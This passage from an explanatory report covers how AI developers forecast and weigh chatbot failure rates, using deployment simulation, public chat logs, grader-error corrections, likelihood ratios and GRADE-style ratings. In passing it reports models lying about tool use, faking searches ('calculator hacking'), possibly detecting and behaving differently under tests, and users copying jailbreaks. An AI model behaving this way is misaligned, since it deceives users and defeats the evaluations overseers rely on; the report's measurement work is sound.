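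Selecting conversations because a model failed in them has a much larger effect. OpenAI keeps a set of Challenging Prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant Challenging Prompts but in only 39 of every 100,000 replies in actual use, so the rate on the selected prompts was about 146 times as high.

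### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Before release, a developer has no log of the new model's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore take conversations from the previous model's log and have the new model continue them, which they call *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's log, and keep each conversation up to that message.
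2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have an AI grader label each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

Suppose a user asked the old model for three recipes and then complained about one. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the recipes, and answers the complaint. The forecast therefore covers one reply at a time, in conversations the old model helped shape.

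One advantage of simulated deployment over conventional tests is that the model has little reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations as real use or tests, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test.

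### How good the forecasts were

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hate, help with violent crime and lying about the use of tools. Nine of them also had Challenging Prompts, so the researchers could compare the two methods over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

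The unselected conversations clearly did better, but nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and over all 27 cases the score was 20 to 16. Also, three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. A larger set of prompts might have done better.

The Challenging Prompts can also overstate how much a new model has improved, and adding more of them would not fix this. On prompts about non-violent crime, the failure rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, but in real use it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. A developer that collects its old models' failures can train those particular failures away while users keep finding others.

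A simpler method, which predicts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did much better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this method in 11 of 20 categories, but the simulation's average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall. The table shows five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's rate in use | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
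|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The score measures how unlikely the observed counts were under each forecast, so common kinds of misbehaviour dominate it. The simulation gained about as much in the category for lying about tools as it lost in the one for fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, it would have had the better average score, so the result depends on one category out of 20 and can't show which method is better.

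The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. This makes sense because the simulation adds its own errors, which are worth accepting only if there is a real change to detect.

The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the software and registered new forecasts before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The figures above use these later forecasts, which are blind but not strictly predictions. The researchers also found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. Correcting it raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

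### The 21-fold error

The simulation's largest error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Predicting that the rate would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own log as well as from GPT-5.2's. Any change in GPT-5.4's behavior when it replays its own conversations must come from the simulation, while any difference between its replies to the two logs comes from the change in conversations. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers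 suspect that the software they used to produce replies differed from the real product's, and say they have since fixed this.

GPT-5.2's log was a decent stand-in for GPT-5.4's, which is reassuring about one kind of selection. But both logs had the same exclusions, so comparing them can't show how GPT-5.4 behaves with Enterprise customers or with attached files.

Simulation is harder when the model acts through tools, because a developer can't let an unreleased model delete real files in a test. The researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. An AI judge then compared real and simulated continuations. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time. This one mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the imitator had the original conversation,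 the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### What an older, opt-in log loses

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's log, but they can use WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected it from April 2023 to May 2024. Anyone who agreed to have their conversations published could use OpenAI's models for free, without an account, through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers.

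*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) shows how unusual these users were by comparing a later, larger edition of WildChat with conversations from randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations. For creative writing, the shares were 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's users were most like Copilot's heaviest users, though the resemblance wasn't close. The larger edition also contains many templated prompts, probably from people running automated tasks.

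Williams and colleagues measured how much less accurate forecasts were when they used WildChat instead of OpenAI's recent logs. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies for 100,000 random WildChat conversations, and compared the resulting forecasts with the models' real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from the recent logs. (A factor of 2 means the forecast was either double or half the real rate.) Both sets of forecasts share most of the simulation's flaws, so the gap mainly reflects differences between the conversations. It combines the effects of WildChat's age and the selection of its users, which the study can't separate.

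The loss is smaller on average than one might expect from conversations that were two to three years old, but some forecasts were very poor. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post that covers two more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use, such as lying about tools. WildChat is little help in forecasting these, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

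WildChat was also only moderately useful for ranking models. When two GPT-5 models were compared, forecasts based on it picked the one with the lower real failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but shouldn't use it to certify that a failure rate is below a limit unless the forecast is many times lower than that limit.

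### Grader error at low rates

An AI grader's *sensitivity* and *specificity* determine how far it distorts a low failure rate. Sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations contain a failure, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 999 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. The apparent failure rate is therefore 0.19%, almost double the true rate, and about half of the flags are false. A false positive rate of only 0.1% has this large an effect because failures are just as rare.

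The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.000899/0.899, which is 0.1%.

The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity very precisely. Suppose it ran the grader on 10,000 conversations that people had judged harmless, and the grader flagged ten. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of harmless conversations flagged runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. Across that range, the corrected failure rate varies from 0.007% to 0.16%.

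Having people check a random sample of 400 flagged conversations takes less work. If 47% are genuine failures and the grader catches 90% of all failures, the true rate is 0.19% × 0.47 / 0.9, or about 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.01 percentage points. If the grader catches only 45%, the true rate is about 0.2%, and only an audit of unflagged conversations could reveal that.

False flags also make changes look smaller. If an update cuts the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the apparent rate falls only from 0.19% to 0.145%. False flags can likewise make a forecast look more accurate than it is. A forecast of 0.05% when the true rate is 0.1% is wrong by a factor of 2, but after grading it would seem wrong by a factor of only 1.3.

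Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so false flags may have made their error factors too small. This problem can't be severe in their rarest categories. Their grader flagged extremism in only 0.8 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2, so false flags can't have been much more common than that. For fabricated facts, the rate was over 300 per 100,000 replies, and false flags could make up a large part of it.

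Real graders, both automatic and human, often disagree. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and the other 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers checked by hand examples of messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, which suggests that each classifier missed many. In Hicke and Tomlinson's validation sample, two human annotators agreed in 62% of conversations on whether the chatbot had completed the user's task.

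OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures for very rare conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would produce the same estimate if nobody had symptoms. The same arithmetic applies to estimates of rare model failures.

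### One deployment is a sample of one

Suppose a developer has solved all these problems and knows that its chatbot gave dangerous advice in exactly 0.1% of conversations. That settles any claim about this product over this period. But for a claim about deployments of the model in general, the units are deployments, and the developer has looked at only one. A survey of villages would have the same problem if it interviewed every household in a single village.

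Deployments of the same model can differ for many reasons. According to *ShareChat* (2025), companies keep training their chatbots on their own users' conversations and feedback, which tends to strengthen each platform's habits. Failures can also come from the software around the model. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulation. The tests caught a set-up that lacked the component for reading the model's commands to other software. A log from another company using the same model would not show that failure.

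How well one deployment's log predicts the failure rate of the next depends on how much failure rates vary between deployments. A common assumption is that they are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviation is a factor of 3, so that about two-thirds of deployments have rates between a third of the typical rate and three times it. The first deployment may itself be unusually safe or unusually dangerous, so the difference between the logarithms of two deployments' rates has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 3, or about 1.55. The 95% range extends 1.96 times that, or about 3.05, in each direction. Since e^3.05 is about 21, the next deployment's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1/21 of the first's to 21 times it.

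Even a perfectly measured rate from one deployment therefore predicts the next deployment's rate only to within a factor of about 21 either way. If the first rate is 0.1%, the second could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 2.1%. Recording another million conversations with the first product wouldn't narrow this range, but logs from other deployments would. The table gives the factor for different spreads, assuming the spread is known and the deployments are random draws from the same distribution.

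| Standard deviation between deployments | Factor with one log | Factor with five logs | Factor if the typical rate is known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 11 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 87 | 32 | 23 |

Estimating the spread requires more than one log. In the 27 cases above, the median change from one ChatGPT model to the next was a factor of 1.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 under the lognormal assumption. With that spread, only about one change in 20 should exceed a factor of 3.1, but four of the 27 did. Two of the four concerned extremism, where the rates are so low that chance explains part of the change. Still, large changes may be more common than the lognormal assumption implies.

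Those are successive models in the same product, with many of the same users. Less similar sources can differ far more. Zhao and colleagues found that a single classifier flagged 5.18% of chatbot replies as toxic in WildChat and 0.28% in ShareGPT, another public collection, a ratio of more than 18. Part of that gap comes from how the conversations were collected, so it doesn't cleanly measure how deployments vary. But it gives no reason to think a factor of 3 is too pessimistic for products with different users.

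### Drift and users who adapt

Logs can also become outdated as evidence about the product they came from. In the GPT-5 logs, misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may have caused some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have been better. A rate from the last two weeks, though less precise, may predict next month's rate better than a three-month average.

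The developer can cause a sudden break in the data by updating the model. In WildChat's first two months, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of users' messages. The flagged share of replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. An average over the months before and after that update would not accurately describe either version of the model.

Usage can also drift as new users join. Over six months of 2024, the share of Copilot conversations that were simple factual queries fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while the share that asked for written text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users and found that individuals barely changed their habits. The drift came mainly from new users, who used the chatbot differently from the start. A developer that follows a fixed group of customers could therefore miss rapid changes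 in its customer base. Its newest customers are probably the best guide to those who will join next.

Users' habits may change more when a model gains new abilities. OpenAI calls this a major concern about its simulation, because nobody in the old log asks for something the old model couldn't do. The researchers saw only modest effects from one GPT-5 model to the next, but caution against assuming the same after a large jump in abilities.

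People who want to misuse a chatbot have the strongest reason to adapt. Zhao and colleagues found that many of them copied *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, word for word from the internet. The seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times in about a million conversations. When people used one of them, a classifier flagged the reply as toxic 71% of the time. Nobody could learn of such a prompt from a log that ended the week before it began to spread.

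### Failures too rare for the log

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be found, because one strange reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

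The search found nothing new, which is good evidence against new misbehaviour at that rate or above if the assumption holds. The only support for that assumption is one success in hindsight, when the same kind of search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a log of a million. But a product with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures in that time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes *importance sampling* instead of brute-force sampling. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. Suppose an altered version of a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 100 tries, and the original gives it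 once in 10 million. Each harmful reply from the altered version then counts as one hundred-thousandth of a reply from the original.

The method estimates how often a model responds harmfully to a particular prompt, but it can't supply prompts that no user in the log has thought of. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for conversations, in which the developer oversamples those most likely to go wrong and then corrects for the oversampling. That would help with rare failures in the kinds of conversation the log contains. They recommend other tests for failures that depend on a new ability, which old conversations may never require. A red-team panel is better suited to finding these failures because its members can try things that no customer has yet had a reason to do.

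## Putting a weight on the evidence and combining sources

Anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to release will probably have a mix of staff surveys, panel results and logs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data, incident reports, capability evaluations and uplift studies among the evidence that a risk model must integrate. How to do this is unsettled. Kaur calculates the weight of one source at a time and leaves how to combine different kinds of evidence as an open research question.

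### A likelihood ratio that includes selection and publication

*Evidential weight* is how far a piece of evidence should shift belief in a claim once the way it was selected is allowed for. As a likelihood ratio, it is

evidential weight = P(this report reaches us, if the claim is true) / P(this report reaches us, if the claim is false)

A report reaches us only if the system behaved in a certain way, the selection mechanism put certain cases in the sample, and somebody decided to publish. The likelihood ratios for random samples covered only the system's behaviour.

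For the red-team procedure that succeeds on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign favoured "acceptable" by a factor of nine. Suppose the company instead runs five independent campaigns and publishes one clean campaign if it has any. An acceptable system will almost certainly produce at least one clean campaign, but an unsafe one will do so 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), so the published result favours "acceptable" by a factor of only 2.4. With 20 campaigns, the factor is 1.1. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) states the general rule that a Bayesian should not change their belief in response to evidence that would be one-sided whatever the truth was.

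A company's decision to publish a test result doesn't always change the result's weight as evidence. If the company runs one test, publishes only when it finds three failures or fewer, and reports the exact count, then the chance of publication given that count is the same whether or not the system is safe, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The weight does change if the company chooses which of several tests to publish, or if its decision depends on something readers can't see. If readers know that the company ran a test, its decision not to publish can also be evidence.

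Medical researchers face the same problem with journals. EASE's *Sources of dissemination bias* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, explains that studies with statistically significant results or larger effects are more likely to be published, and that both authors and journals can contribute to this. An AI developer that publishes its own system card acts as both author and journal.

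### Keynes's sense of weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), used "weight" differently, to mean the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. Roughly, he treated probability as the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight as their sum. New relevant evidence can raise or lower a conclusion's probability, but it always adds weight in his sense.

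Keynes illustrated the difference between probability and the weight of evidence with two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other contains them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but we know much more about the first urn. Similarly, one developer may give even odds that its chatbot is safe because nobody has tested it, while another gives even odds because a log favours "safe" by 20 to 1 and an audit favours "unsafe" by 20 to 1. The net likelihood ratio is 1 for both developers, but the second has far more evidence.

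The two kinds of weight can also change in opposite ways, so that one rises while the other falls. If a developer learns that users often delete conversations that went wrong, it has more relevant evidence than before, but its log supports a much weaker conclusion. Keynes doubted that his idea had much practical significance and could find no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. From here on, "weight" means the likelihood ratio.

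### Two failures in 10,000 conversations

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a log of 10,000 conversations, two of which contain a failure, and wants to know whether the chatbot's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. If failures are rare and independent, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing exactly two when the expected number is m is e^(−m) × m²/2.

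1. *Treat the log as a random sample.* At the higher rate, m is 10 and the probability of two failures is e^(−10) × 100/2, or 0.00227. At the lower rate, m is 1 and the probability is e^(−1) × 1/2, or 0.184. Dividing 0.184 by 0.00227 gives 81, so the log favours the lower rate by 81 to 1.
2. *Suppose that failing conversations were logged at one fifth of the normal rate.* The expected numbers fall to 2 and 0.2. The probability of two failures is now e^(−2) × 4/2, or 0.271, at the higher rate and e^(−0.2) × 0.04/2, or 0.0164, at the lower one. The log favours the higher rate by about 17 to 1.
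3. *Give each of these accounts of the logging an even chance.* At the higher rate, the probability of two failures is the average of 0.00227 and 0.271, or 0.136. At the lower rate, it is the average of 0.184 and 0.0164, or 0.100.
4. *Divide.* 0.136/0.100 is about 1.4, in favour of the higher rate.

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a probability of about 1% after step 1 and 58% after step 4. Step 3 has to average the probabilities. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 81 and 1/17, would give about 40 in favour of the lower rate, which is badly wrong.

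The result changes so much because only two explanations fit the log well. Either the chatbot is fairly safe and the log is complete, or the chatbot is ten times worse and the log is missing most of its failures. Both fit the count, so the result depends almost entirely on how plausible it is that the log is missing that many failures.

| Chance that failing conversations were logged at one fifth of the normal rate | What two failures in 10,000 favour |
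|---|---|
| 0% | The lower rate, 81 to 1 |
| 1% | The lower rate, 37 to 1 |
| 10% | The lower rate, 5.7 to 1 |
| 25% | The lower rate, 2.0 to 1 |
| 42% | Neither |
| 50% | The higher rate, 1.4 to 1 |
| 100% | The higher rate, 17 to 1 |

The strength of the selection also matters. If there is an even chance that failing conversations were logged at half the normal rate, instead of one fifth, the log favours the lower failure rate by 3 to 1.

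Selective publication can also reverse the result. Suppose the logging was fair, but the developer had five logs of 10,000 conversations each and published only the one with the fewest failures, which was two. If the failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the best of the five logs would very probably have had none or one, and the chance of it having exactly two would be 0.13%. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, that chance would be 1.1%. For a reader who knows how the developer chose the log, it therefore favors the higher rate by about 9 to 1.

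### Whose probabilities?

One objection is that the even chance and the one fifth are made up. Another analyst would choose different numbers, and a developer could choose numbers that suit it.

The usual reply is that leaving the bias out also assumes a number. An analyst who reports 81 to 1 has set the probability of under-logging to zero. That is the top row of the table, and it is harder to defend than most of the other rows. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) make this argument about medical studies in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*. They accept that judging the size of a bias is controversial, but point out that reviewers already make stronger judgements when they exclude some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect.

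The reply shows that zero isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that 50% is right, and a made-up probability can look more scientific than it is. Publishing the whole table is safer. Readers then need only decide whether the chance of such under-logging is clearly below 42%. Knowing how many conversations users delete, and whether the deleted ones tend to follow a complaint, can help them decide.

### Bias-adjusted synthesis in medicine

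Turner and colleagues developed their method using a decision by Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) on whether to offer routine anti-D injections to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. These women can become sensitised to their baby's blood, which endangers later babies. Anti-D is a blood product that prevents sensitisation. A review had found 11 relevant studies, most of poor quality, and NICE relied mainly on the two that best matched British practice.

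Turner and colleagues instead kept eight studies, only one of them a randomised trial, and adjusted each for its likely biases. They defined the target question, then wrote down an idealised version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws in its conduct. Differences between the real and idealised studies cause *internal bias*. Differences between the idealised study and the target question, such as a Swedish hospital's use of another dose, cause *external bias*.

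Four assessors then judged the size of each bias separately. For many of the biases, the question was what apparent effect the bias could produce if the injections did nothing. Each assessor marked a range that was twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it, because people judge moderate ranges like this better than nearly certain ones. For biases that add to the result, the adjustment is simple:

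adjusted estimate = reported estimate − expected total bias

adjusted variance = sampling variance + variance of the total bias

The analyst then averages the adjusted results, giving less weight to studies with a larger variance. Biases that multiply the effect, such as a weaker dose, need a slightly longer formula.

Before adjustment, the combined odds of sensitisation with routine injections were 0.28 times the odds without them, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. After adjustment, the figure was 0.25, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The variance almost tripled, but the evidence for the injections was still strong. The largest of the eight studies, one of the two that NICE had relied on, lost the most information. Adjusting for additive biases alone almost doubled its standard error and cut its information to about a quarter.

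The four assessors reached similar results, with odds ratios from 0.25 to 0.31 when each person's judgements were used alone. But the four were the paper's own authors, so they may have shared assumptions, and they say a team from several disciplines would be better. The effort was modest, as each study took an assessor about an hour, plus at least an hour's preparation, and one person spent three hours or more on its checklist.

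The method can be adapted to a failure rate, although Turner and colleagues note that estimating a rate in one group would require a different checklist. Suppose a log of 100,000 conversations contains 20 failures, or 1 in 5,000. The interval that allows only for chance runs from roughly 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 3,200. An assessor thinks failing conversations were logged at between one fifth of the normal rate and the full rate, and gives two-to-one odds that the truth lies in that range. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 0.45, so the adjusted estimate is 1 in 2,200. The interval now runs from about 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 430. Even with an unlimited log, it would extend a factor of 4.8 either side of the estimate, because the uncertainty about how failures were logged would remain.

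Giving a biased source less influence doesn't correct for the direction of its bias. Nandram and Rao discount one of their two samples with a *power prior*, which raises its likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one quarter, the 81 to 1 likelihood ratio from the small log would become 3 to 1. No power in that range can make the log favour the higher rate, although allowing for an even chance of under-logging does. Turner and colleagues criticise numerical quality scores for a similar reason, because the scores ignore the direction of a bias. A discount is reasonable when nobody knows which way a source errs, but if failures are known to be missing, the estimate itself has to be corrected.

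Past studies can inform the assessors' numbers. Medical researchers have compared the results of careful and careless trials across many reviews. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine those comparisons with expert assessments of each trial. OpenAI's comparisons of its forecasts with real failure rates could begin a similar record for AI. At present, most assessors would have little more than their own experience to rely on.

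### Three reports that agree

Suppose a staff trial, a red-team panel and a log all indicate that a system is safe. Each would do so 90% of the time if the system were safe and 18% of the time if it were unsafe, so each has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 125 to 1 in favour of "safe".

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would make all three indicate safety regardless. For example, all three might use an automatic grader that can't recognise the failure. The probability of three favourable reports is then

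- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9³, or 0.756, if the system is safe
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18³, or 0.105, if it is unsafe.

The ratio is about 7, so allowing for a flaw that is probably absent removes almost all the benefit of having three sources. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would reduce the ratio from 125 to about 46.

| Number of favourable reports | Factor for "safe" if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
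|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 125 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 625 | 6.8 |
| 10 | About 10 million | 4.1 |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 2.1 |

After the third report, further agreement makes the case weaker. Each sound report on a safe system still has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, so 20 in a row without one would be surprising, and a flaw in the reporting becomes the better explanation. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and cryptographers' tests for prime numbers. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

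Few developers could estimate the chance of a shared flaw. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends using upper and lower limits on the joint probability unless someone has demonstrated independence. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail together between 0% and 10% of the time, whereas assuming independence would give 2%. By the same reasoning, the chance that all three reports wrongly indicate safety on an unsafe system is between 0% and 18%, and the chance that all three are right on a safe system is between 70% and 90%. In the worst case, the combined factor is 0.70/0.18, or 3.9, which is lower than the factor for a single report.

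A cruder remedy is to count related evidence only once. *LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with language models, groups items that share a source, such as several web pages quoting one report, and keeps one item from each group. This works well for a system card, a blog post and a press article that all describe the same log, but it is too strict for a panel and a log that share only a grader, since the panel still adds some evidence.

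Different sources can share a flaw that comes from the model itself. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a trial and a panel may both record the same good behaviour. Kaur argues that such tests, however many there are, can't together provide more information than passes through the model's choice of how to behave.

### Which kinds of evidence corroborate each other

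Two sources corroborate each other if they bear on the same claim and are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The table shows how much the typical flaws of the three kinds of evidence overlap.

| Flaw | Internal user study | Red-team panel | Single-deployment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses what to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harms that the developer didn't predict go unnoticed | Yes | Partly, since testers can improvise | Partly, if analysts search for new kinds of failure |
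| An AI grader misses failures | Rarely | Often | Often |
| The model may detect a test | In some trials | Yes | Unlikely |
| People with harmful intent are missing | Yes | Yes, though testers imitate them | Partly, since some opt out or delete conversations |
| Participants work for the developer | Often | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The mix of requests is artificial | Often | Yes | No |
| Users delete or withhold conversations that went wrong | Sometimes, by not answering | Rarely | Yes |

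A panel and a log are usually the best pair. The panel's testers attack the system in ways that few customers would, and the log has the real mix of requests that the panel lacks. The main weakness they share is the grader, and the developer can fix this by having people check samples of both. In the model above, two reports with a 1% chance of a shared flaw favour "safe" by 19 to 1, so they are stronger evidence than three reports with a 10% chance of one.

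A user study and a log can corroborate each other about ordinary failures. Staff in the study may notice the next day that a coding assistant deleted a file, which a grader reading the logged conversation could miss. Neither source provides much evidence about attackers. A user study and a panel are the weakest pair if the same employees, or their colleagues, took part in both.

Agreement between sources is also weak evidence if they concern different claims. A log without attachments, however low its failure rate, has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that uploaded documents can no longer trick the bank's assistant. An analyst has to write down one claim and weigh every source against it before multiplying the likelihood ratios.

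All three kinds of evidence usually pass through the developer, so a source that the developer doesn't control can add more than another internal test. METR found this when it relied on the lack of outside reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research.

### GRADE and other graded scales

Many organisations prefer to rate evidence in words rather than likelihood ratios. The best-known scale in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write guidelines. Reviewers rate their certainty in the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. In GRADE's classic form, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons or raise it for any of three, usually by one level and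 sometimes by two. The examples in the table are invented.

| GRADE's reason | Effect on certainty | A parallel in AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | Users delete conversations that went wrong |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Two similar products have very different failure rates |
| Indirectness | Lowers | The claim is about uploaded files, but the log has none |
| Imprecision | Lowers | The log contains only two failures |
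| Publication bias | Lowers | The developer publishes one campaign out of five |
| Large effect | Raises | A repair cuts failures a hundredfold |
| Dose-response gradient | Raises | Failures fall steadily as the developer tightens a filter |
| Remaining biases would work against the finding | Raises | Even flagged conversations, which overstate the failure rate, meet the limit |

GRADE improves on two other common methods, consequence-likelihood matrices and quality scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions the matrices as a common way to combine qualitative ratings. They classify a risk by how bad and how likely it is, but don't show how good the evidence for the likelihood was. Quality scores add up points for a study's features, some of which may have nothing to do with bias. GRADE's reviewers have to name each reason for a rating, so a reader can dispute a specific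 reason instead of a total score.

A scale like this also makes reviewers check for problems they might have overlooked, without forcing them to invent a probability of under-logging. A developer could apply it to every claim in a system card in an afternoon.

But a grade doesn't show the size of each problem, and often doesn't show its direction. For example, the log with two failures was offered as evidence for the lower failure rate. Because it isn't a random sample, a reviewer following GRADE would probably start it at low, then reduce it to very low for risk of bias and imprecision. A reader would probably take that grade as weak support for the lower rate. But if the chance of under-logging is 50%, the log is slight evidence for the higher rate. If the chance is 10%, the log favours the lower rate by 5.7 to 1. The grade could easily be the same in both cases.

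GRADE also has no separate heading for flaws that several sources share. Reviewers lower the rating when results conflict, but this penalty doesn't apply when three sources agree because they are wrong for the same reason. A reviewer who suspects a shared flaw can count it under risk of bias, but a one-level reduction is the same whether the flaw has cut the combined factor from 125 to 46 or to 7.

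A developer can avoid most of this by publishing the likelihood ratio next to the grade, along with the chances of bias and of a shared flaw used to calculate the ratio. Readers who want a quick judgement can use the grade, and those who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

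## Using the weighted evidence in a policy decision

To decide whether to release a system, a regulator or a developer's safety committee needs more than a likelihood ratio. It also has to judge how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before the evidence arrived, and how much worse it is to approve an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one. It can then calculate how strong the evidence has to be.

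### The decision threshold

Let L be the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong delay. If a wrong delay costs 1 unit, approving has an expected cost of P(unsafe) × L, and delaying has an expected cost of P(acceptable) × 1. Approval is the better choice when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(acceptable)

This means that the odds of "unsafe", after the evidence, are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the rule is to approve when

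likelihood ratio for "unsafe" ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur derives the same threshold for red-team results. If a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong delay and the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the threshold is 1/50, or 0.02.

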